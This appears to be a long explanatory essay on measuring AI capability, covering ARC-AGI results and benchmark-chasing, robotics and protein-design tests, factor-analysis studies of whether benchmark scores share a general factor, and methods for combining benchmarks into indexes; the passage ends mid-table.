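The next version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. It kept the format but used more complicated rules, so people needed about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 o3 solved 53.0% of the hidden puzzles in the old version and 3.0% of those in the new one, where any score below 5% is probably noise. People did much better on the new puzzles, with an average score of 60% according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tests. The drop in o3's score is roughly what we would expect from benchmark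 chasing, but a model with real but limited reasoning ability could also fail when the puzzles need more steps.

Scores then rose quickly. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that now runs the tests, suspected that training on similar puzzles explained part of the rise. While solving one puzzle, a version of Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC puzzles use these codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC, so the model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

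Hidden puzzles offer little protection against this kind of preparation. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles like the public ones, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough, the model will have practised almost everything in the test. ARC Prize could not tell whether developers had done this deliberately or how much it had helped. MMLU has the same problem, though it uses multiple-choice questions instead of puzzles.

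### ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize made its third version, released in March 2026, much less like any publicly available material. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, in which players are not told the rules or the goal. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and work largely by different rules, so practising on the public ones should help less. A game qualified only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it on their first attempt.

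A player's score on each level is the number of actions people take divided by the number the player takes, squared. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets (10/20)², or 25%. A low total can therefore come from solving levels with too many actions as well as from failing them.

The table gives official scores, most of them from ARC Prize's reports, including *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figures appear in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

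| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

The standard setup put models at a disadvantage, so the scores from March are weaker evidence for the benchmark-chasing view than they seem. The best models of the day achieved almost nothing on games that ordinary people could finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When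 OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise the record, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

The later scores raise the opposite doubt, because by then developers could have trained for such games. Claude Opus 5 is the best case to examine because it was also tested on Witness, a similar set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning that was still private. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the Witness results. Opus 5 was about 10 points ahead of Anthropic's Fable models on ARC-AGI-3, but it was statistically level with Fable 5 on Witness, where its improvement over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller. It stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a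 less familiar way.

Ning thought that this pattern fitted training on games of the same type, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game could be an isolated failure, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. So part of the gain carried over to a test that the developer had not seen, but a larger part apparently did not. This is only one model and one small private test, but it is the closest that the ARC evidence comes to the experiment with the equally hard new test. Neither view fully fits the result.

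### What the gap between the setups means

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, adds the memory features a developer has built for its own products, such as keeping the model's private reasoning and compressing long histories.

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's standard score of 62.7% and its score of 99.9% with the adapter mainly reflects memory. ARC Prize ran the model at six reasoning settings. Its standard scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while its scores with the adapter ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, even with reasoning set to "none". The model could evidently work out the games but often couldn't retain what it had learned. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels.

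A harness with built-in strategies, by contrast, can raise a model's score on one game without helping on another. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tried these on the other public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Even a broader method can depend heavily on people's ideas about how to play. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had unchanged Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and plan with it. They also gave games with low scores to a stronger model and kept the better result, which is similar, on a small scale, to publishing the best of several attempts.

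Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra's top score relied on software that rival developers couldn't use. The objection matters for ranking models, because scores from these adapted setups reflect each model together with its own company's software. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the score, because Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.7% with Anthropic's equivalent. Fable leads Astra by almost nine points on the standard setup and trails by two on the adapted one, where both models are so close to the maximum that the difference means little.

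Neither setup can show how much a model had practised. A model that had trained on thousands of imitation ARC games would benefit whether or not it could keep its private reasoning. ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress towards generalisation but not proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

### Can a language model control a robot?

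Better evidence might come from tasks that language model developers don't usually compete over. On 25 November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the model writes and runs code to direct the 29-joint robot, while a separate controller keeps it balanced. The model gets five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and can save instructions for itself. It is then tested in rooms with different layouts and lighting.

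GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, but comparing it with earlier models is more useful for judging the prediction about new tests. The scores below are out of 100 and include credit for partly finished tasks.

| Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 28.4 |
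| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 20.6 |

All three later models gained more than 20 points on this test, where they should have gained little if developers had improved only at famous tests. This is strong evidence that some improvement carries over, but it doesn't show that the models gained as much here as on the famous tests, because points on different tests aren't comparable.

How surprising the gains are depends on what the companies had trained their models to do. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it advertised the model's skill at 3D modelling and at using computers. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes how an OpenAI employee and others then found that it could also steer robot arms, which shocked some roboticists. That skill seems to have come from training for other things. By November, Anthropic was advertising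 progress in robotics. Its launch text for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, mentions progress even on robotics tasks for which the model had "never explicitly been trained". That phrase leaves open how many other robotics tasks Anthropic did train it for. Astra's unexpected skill in September is therefore better evidence of general ability than the improvement between September and November.

The test also lets models turn an unfamiliar job into a familiar one. They control the robot by writing code, and developers train them heavily on programming. The models failed mostly at grasping, where code helps less. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models placed five dishes in all. Similarly, in Anthropic's own trials, models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks by supervising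 a ready-made controller.

A model's rank also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, an academic robotics benchmark with 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra did very well at tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, and poorly at precise movements. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

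### Can it design a protein?

Protein design is a stricter test in one respect, because a laboratory can check whether a new design works. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) reported that the company's general models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five medically important targets. A specialised model then proposed the chains of amino acids that would fold into those shapes, and other models helped choose which candidates to make. Of 322 candidates, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, and only one was for the hardest.

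The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates. OpenAI says these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs beforehand and on what they count as attachment. On MotifBench, a set of 30 computer-based design problems with the same criteria for both models, 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's latest internal model passed, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

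It is hard to say whether this comes from general ability or from biological training data. Head Topics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the biology data it used. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, mentions scientists who suspect that some of the results reproduce training data. Simple copying can't explain all of the results, because OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 three unpublished protein shapes and asked for amino acid chains to match, and 14 of the 107 resulting proteins attached to their targets. For one of these shapes, two chains that differed in 44 positions both showed signs of working. The model could still have learned general patterns from large collections of protein data, but specialised models work that way too.

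The laboratory tests included no older model, so they can't be used to measure how much newer models gained, but a computer-based test of a related skill can. The test involved predicting a protein's full structure and was scored from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and the internal model scored 0.38, while a specialised model scored 0.93. OpenAI's models are improving with each generation even at this task, where they remain far behind the specialised model. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from better reasoning and how much from more biology data, because they don't know how much protein data each generation was trained on.

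## Do scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together?

The robot and protein tests show how a few models did at one unfamiliar job. Leaderboards allow a broader check because they list hundreds or thousands of models' scores on the same benchmarks. One number can summarise most of a model's scores if models that do well at algebra also tend to do well at law and programming, but not if those scores are unrelated. The method for checking this comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have argued ever since about what that means.

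### How to measure agreement between tests

The scores in this table are invented. The average on each test is 50.

| Model | Algebra | Physics | Law | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 35 | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 60 | 75 | 65 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 55 | 55 |

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if models that score above average on one test tend to do so on the other, and 0 if there is no such tendency. Model A, for example, is 30 points below average in algebra and 20 below in law, and multiplying the two gives 600. Doing the same for the other four models gives 0, 0, 375 and 150, and the five products add up to 1,125. Dividing by 1,609, which adjusts for how widely scores spread on each test, gives a correlation of 0.70 between algebra and law.

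Scores on all six pairs of tests in the table correlate positively, with an average correlation of 0.72. The correlation is 0.98 between the two science tests and 0.96 between law and history. It is lower, from 0.47 to 0.70, for the four pairs that match a science test with law or history.

Correlation doesn't measure how fast scores rise, so even a very high correlation between benchmarks doesn't show whether AI is improving at the same rate in every area. If three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 51, 52 and 53 on another, the tests correlate perfectly, though progress on the first looks ten times as fast.

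### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables, called factors. With a single factor, the equation for each score is

z = λg + e

Here z is a model's score on a test, in standard deviations from the average, and g is the model's level on the factor. The loading, λ, is how strongly scores on that test depend on the factor, and e covers whatever is specific to the test, such as luck or an awkward answer format. If g is all that two tests have in common, their correlation equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72.

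A general factor is a single unobserved variable that accounts for most of what scores on different tests share. The invented table has one, but it isn't enough to explain the correlations. Loadings in this equation can't exceed 1, so algebra and physics, which correlate at 0.98, must each have a loading of at least 0.98, and law and history must each have one of at least 0.96. Algebra and history would then have to correlate at 0.94 or more, but their correlation in the table is 0.65. A second factor on which only law and history load would account for the difference.

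Extra factors always improve the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. Most rules start from eigenvalues, which measure how much of the variation in the scores lies along each independent direction. Each test contributes 1, so the eigenvalues for these four tests add up to 4. The largest is 3.16, or 79% of the total, and the next is 0.80, or 20%.

Under Kaiser's rule, researchers keep a factor if its eigenvalue is above 1, because it then accounts for more variation than a single test does. By that rule, the table has one factor. Researchers who add factors until they cover 85% of the variation would keep two, so the number of factors is open to dispute even with only four tests and five models. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many random tables of the same size and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those from the random tables.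 In the Hull method, researchers balance the fit against the number of factors.

### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of test results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using the Hull method, the researchers settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. Models with better comprehension tended to be better at the other two as well.

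Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, tended to reason better (a correlation of 0.44) but predict text worse (−0.50). If instruction tuning causes both differences, a developer can improve one ability while making another worse, and a single number would hide this. But the evidence is thin, since more than half of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three factors also scored 0.70 on one standard measure of fit, below the minimum of 0.90 that social scientists usually want.

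A larger study soon gave a different picture. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. According to Kearns (2025), in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac first tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but no such grouping fitted acceptably. The arrangement that did fit had a general factor behind all the tests, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge.

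The full title of their paper asks whether the result indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. Psychologists use "achievement" for what a person has learned, as opposed to the ability to learn or reason. A model could lead on all twelve tests because its developers had taught it the material for each one.

### Why researchers find different numbers of factors

Later studies differ even more. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025) report eight factors, while Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026) report one. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) prefer a general factor plus a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. Kearns found five factors within a single benchmark of varied reasoning puzzles, BIG-Bench Hard.

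| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | How they chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Hull method |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | Trying out structures based on human abilities |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
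| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | 7 | Comparing six possible structures |

Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for choosing the number of factors. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number. When they tried six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. The eight factors reappeared almost unchanged when the researchers left out 30% of the models at random. But the factor for social and ethical judgment, though stable, is minor. No benchmark has a loading above 0.38 on it, so it explains at most about 14% of the variation in scores on any benchmark.

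Maimon and colleagues also required their factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, explains that this requirement spreads whatever all the tests share across several factors, so no single factor looks general. Eight independent skills and one general factor may therefore describe much the same data.

The choice of tests matters too, because a factor can appear only if several of the tests depend on it. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks commonly treated as measures of a model's intelligence. Their single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Maimon and colleagues included tests of grammar, sentiment, summarisation and social bias, which leave more room for models to be strong on some tests and weak on others.

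Haznitrama and colleagues built their own benchmark, NeuroCognition, by adapting three psychological tests, and ran ten models on it. The models' average score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But their scores on the picture puzzles, in which the solver completes a pattern of shapes, hardly correlated with the standard average (0.09). The picture-puzzle scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, though only six models had results on both. These figures are rough because so few models were tested, but a broader set of benchmarks that included several visual puzzles might well have produced a second factor.

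Large samples make small factors easier to find. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is stronger than those that appear by chance in random tables of the same size. Chance patterns are much weaker in a table with 4,395 rows than in one with few rows, which helps explain why Kearns could keep five factors from one benchmark. But Hardy and colleagues warn that the thousands of models on such leaderboards are not independent. Many are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of models suggests, and the most copied families have too much influence.

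The size of the largest factor is also hard to compare between studies. The largest of Kearns's five factors accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests share, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues' largest factor accounted for 75% of all variation, including variation specific to each test. But across the studies, most benchmark scores correlate positively, usually quite strongly.

### How much of the general factor is model size?

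Most of a language model's test scores can be predicted from its number of parameters, the numerical values adjusted during training. Larger models generally do better, so a sample that mixes small and large ones will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Psychologists who test people have no comparable design specification that predicts most of their scores.

Kearns measured how much of the agreement model size explains. Across 4,395 open models from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, scores on the 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard had an average correlation of 0.64. Scores on similar puzzles correlated at up to 0.93, while scores on a sports quiz and a puzzle about who is lying correlated at only 0.11. Kearns then predicted each model's score on each part from its size, subtracted the prediction and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48, about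 three quarters of its original value, so size explains part of the agreement between tests.

A prediction exercise in the same thesis supports this. Kearns hid one of the 19 parts at a time and tried to predict the best models' scores on it. Predictions based on model size and scores on the other 18 parts were more accurate than predictions from size alone in all 19 cases, with about a third of the average squared error. Models of equal size evidently differ in ways that carry over from one puzzle to another.

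Kearns nevertheless argues that the dominant factor mostly reflects model size. In a revised analysis that adjusted for size, the largest factor's share fell from 72% to 41%. But Kearns had also changed the scale of the scores. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the new scale stretches differences near both ends, so a step from 95% to 98% counts about as much as one from 50% to 72%. When Kearns used this scale without adjusting for size, the largest factor's share was again 41%. The change of scale was enough to produce the drop, so the drop is poor evidence that the factor reflects size. The largest factor's share can therefore depend on how researchers express the scores.

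Hardy and colleagues studied models from the same leaderboard but analysed their answers to individual questions. They compared six structures, partly by how well each predicted answers that weren't used to fit it. A structure with one general factor and a factor for each benchmark did best overall. Its predictions scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. The general factor rose reliably with model size. After accounting for that factor, size had little effect on most benchmarks, except the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro.

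The benchmark-specific factors varied with training instead. Once the general factor was accounted for, models trained to follow instructions did much better on IFEval, which tests that skill, but tended to do worse on MuSR, a reasoning test. This fits the trade-off that Burnell and colleagues reported in a far smaller sample, although the models in both studies also differed in other ways.

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for size, training and who had submitted them. This ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 10%, but only one model stayed in the top 1%. Either score can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but which model comes first depends heavily on the method.

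### What happens after allowing for release dates

Companies now rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, used release dates instead. Time, like size, can create correlations. Among schoolchildren aged six to sixteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age, but there is little reason to expect a correlation among children of the same age. Similarly, if AI models improve at everything from year to year, unrelated skills will correlate in a sample that spans several years.

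Zhu's data come from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the robot test, as it stood on 6 July 2026. The firm runs every test itself with the same harness, so the scores don't depend on what developers choose to report. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each of them one model at one reasoning setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid or practical work:

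- GDPval compares the quality of professional work
- Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets jobs on a computer's command line
- τ³-Banking covers banking procedures
- τ²-Bench tests the use of tools in conversations with a simulated user

Zhu calls these the economic benchmarks. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, above its chance level of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its chance level of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. Haznitrama and colleagues reached the same result, but they used an earlier version of the same leaderboard, so the two studies are not independent.

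Zhu extracted three factors to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor would by definition account for 100% of the common variance (the variation that the tests share). The first accounted for 74.5%. A curve fitted to the models' release dates alone explained about half of the differences between models on this factor (R² of 0.505).

Zhu then removed the time trend. For each benchmark, Zhu used a straight line to predict scores from release dates, then repeated the factor analysis on the differences between actual and predicted scores. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true effect could be large or zero. Zhu reports the result as a failure because the drop was below the 15-point threshold set before the analysis.

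Other versions of the calculation gave larger drops. One version used a single entry per model instead of several reasoning settings, which left 89 models. The share then fell by 24.1 points, from a higher start of 90.2% to about 66%. The exact effect of release dates is therefore uncertain, but one factor remained dominant in both versions. Among models released around the same time, those that score well on one benchmark still tend to score well on others.

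As Zhu acknowledges, this adjustment removes real progress along with the time trend, because newer models have better data and training. A straight line may also miss part of the trend if progress sped up during the period.

Zhu also asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't. Under the rule fixed in advance, they don't, because parallel analysis still kept only one factor after the adjustment. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But so did Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific programming, and a knowledge test that penalises invented answers. That factor looks more like skill at long tasks with tools than economic value, and it overlapped strongly with the other two factors.

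### Can one number predict a benchmark it has not included?

A summary is more useful if it also predicts results that weren't used to make it. Zhu held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, always for models left out of the fitting. One set of predictions used only each model's average score on those eleven, and the other used the model's levels on three factors.

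The average alone predicted 77.1% of the variation (R²) in the hidden scores, while the three factors predicted 80.8%. If scores on a benchmark typically varied by 15 points around the mean, the typical error would shrink from about 7.1 points to 6.5. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. The gain was about as large on the eight other benchmarks, so the information that an average misses isn't specific to economic tasks.

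Zhu obtained these results with ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum of the inputs, and another linear method gave similar results. Two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds, gave the opposite result: the average beat the three factors on all four economic benchmarks, and by a much wider margin. The linear results deserve more weight because the tree methods predicted worse with either set of inputs, and 96 models provide little data for them to learn from. But Zhu's advance plan didn't specify a method, and the three factors' advantage isn't robust, since it depends on which method is used.

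The comparison also made prediction fairly easy. When Zhu hid Terminal-Bench v2.1, for example, the inputs still included the harder Terminal-Bench test and the three other economic benchmarks. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would better show whether general test scores predict practical work. Zhu notes that this test remains to be done.

The dominant factor in an analysis of this kind is not necessarily a better measure of general ability than a simple average. The first of the three factors, used alone, predicted only 11% of the variation, far less than the average did. Zhu notes that the data determine this factor's exact direction only weakly.

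The structural and predictive results are compatible because parallel analysis detects only patterns well above chance, which is a high bar with 96 models, while a weaker pattern can still slightly improve a prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, takes a similar position. It assigns each model one number because that number predicts scores well, but it also mentions an analysis by Burnham that found a second component in nearly the same data.

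### Does a general factor mean a general ability?

If every developer had separate teams for mathematics, law and programming, and no team's work helped another's, a richer developer could still give all its teams more money, and its models would then lead in all three subjects. Scores across developers would correlate strongly, and factor analysis would find a general factor. The equation z = λg + e fits equally well whether g stands for a company's budget or an ability. Zhu likewise notes that high correlations over time are equally consistent with one capability and with several that improve together.

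Training for every popular test could have the same effect. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU that a regular pattern can also be hidden when some models have trained for the test more than others. They compared models on one benchmark at a time, so we don't yet know whether giving every model the same practice would raise or lower the correlations between benchmarks.

The correlations also depend on which models are included. Leaderboards mostly list general-purpose assistants, which companies design to do well at everything. If they also included chess programs, translation systems and the specialised protein models that still beat GPT-6.2 at predicting structures, the correlations would be much lower. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests. A general factor therefore partly reflects which products companies build and release.

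There are still good reasons to expect different benchmarks to measure some shared ability. Language models learn from broadly similar text by similar methods, and almost every benchmark requires them to understand a question and keep track of several steps. But if each test draws on a different mixture of such skills, a general factor will appear even though no single skill explains all the scores.

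Forecasts depend heavily on what causes the general factor. If a single ability is growing, models should soon improve at tasks nobody has worked on. If increased spending is improving many separate skills, progress on a new task will depend on whether a company decides to pay for it.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct evidence would come from giving one of two copies of a model extra training in mathematics only, then testing both in law, translation and planning. If a single ability lies behind the scores and the training raises it, results should improve everywhere, and most on the tests with the highest loadings. If the skills are separate, only mathematics should improve. Leaderboards can't replace this experiment, because the models on them differ in many ways at once. The closest leaderboard evidence is the result on instruction tuning, where gains on one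 test went with losses on another. That is evidence against the idea that all scores move with one quantity, though they could still have a large component in common.

Comparing models with equal resources would test the budget explanation. If agreement between tests disappeared among models with the same size, date, training computation and data, the general factor would be a measure of resources. Studies so far have made only part of this comparison. Much of the agreement remained when Kearns controlled for size and when Zhu controlled for date, but neither size nor date shows how much a company spent on data or later training. Zhu knew the training computation of only 58 models.

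The timing of improvements could also help distinguish separate skills from a shared ability. If a developer discloses that it concentrated on programming for one release and on law for the next, its scores provide a natural test. Each score should jump when the developer turns to that subject if the skills are separate, but law scores should already rise in the programming release if the two subjects draw on a shared ability.

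To check for benchmark chasing, researchers could run many models on a set of obscure tasks and see whether these load on the general factor as strongly as the famous benchmarks do. Low loadings would suggest either that the factor largely reflects preparation for the famous benchmarks or that the new tasks need a different skill. To distinguish between these explanations, the set would have to include obscure versions of familiar subjects. The picture puzzles and the robot test provide conflicting evidence, but both involved ten models or fewer, too few for a factor analysis.

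## How can many benchmarks be combined into one scale?

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is to average their scores. Zhu's plain average of eleven benchmarks predicted most of the variation in scores on a twelfth, so a combined score can be useful even if nobody knows why the tests agree. The alternative is to estimate how hard each test is and give models more credit for doing well on the harder ones, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does.

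### A weighted average

Artificial Analysis, whose leaderboard supplied Zhu's data, publishes an average called the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components for version 5.0.1 (November 2026), in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
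| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated office software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific jobs on the command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
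| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for accuracy (10%) and for not inventing answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions of reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

A collection of model profiles by machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives Mistral Large 4 scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tests. The average of these scores is 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0.

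Every component must be on a scale from 0 to 100% before it can go into the average, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based partly on comparisons between two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis converts the rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a model rated 1,500 gets 50%, which adds 7.5 points to its index score. Elo ratings can drift as new models join the comparison, so the firm freezes each model's rating when it adds the model.

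The weights are a matter of judgment. Coding counted for 25% of the index in January 2026, 24% in June, 20% in September and 25% again in October. In version 4.3, from September, Artificial Analysis gave 30% each to agents (now called knowledge work) and general tests, and 20% each to coding and science. With those weights, the same answers would give Mistral Large 4 an average of 28.1 across the four categories instead of 26.0.

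A test's influence on the total also depends on how widely its scores are spread. Suppose two tests each have a weight of 10%, and the leading models score between 30% and 70% on one but between 88% and 92% on the other. The first test can separate two models by up to 4 points in the total, while the second can separate them by only 0.4. So a saturated test has almost no effect on the ranking, even though its official weight is unchanged.

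### What happens when the tests change

A weighted average works well for models that have all taken the same tests, but it's a poor way to follow progress over several years. If a model scores 90% on a component with a weight of 10%, and the firm replaces that component with a new test on which the model scores 20%, the model's total falls by 7 points even though the model hasn't changed.

Something like this happened in January 2026, when version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro, the programming test LiveCodeBench and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new version, compared with 73 on the old one. The index has since dropped more tests, including GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam. It added GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, in January and removed it in October.

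Artificial Analysis can recalculate every total after a small change, as it did in August after choosing a new language model to grade the answers on several tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most totals moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. When the firm adds a component, it has to run each older model on it or leave that model out of the new version. Some older models are no longer available, as METR found when it changed its own tasks, and a model from 2023 would probably score close to zero on most of the current components. Totals from different versions therefore can't go on one curve.

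Models with totals under both versions make it possible to compare the two. If the same models score 73 on one set of tests and 50 on another, the second set is harder, and their scores give a rough estimate of how much harder.

### A scale for models and tests together

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this idea to individual benchmarks. Three researchers at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work, started from item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

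score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale so that one can be subtracted from the other. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. The slope is shallower when a benchmark mixes easy and very hard questions.

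The table applies the equation to two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 4. The capabilities of the first four models are estimates from the paper, and the last model is invented.

| Model | Capability | Easier test (D = 2.0) | Harder test (D = 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 47% | 1.6% |
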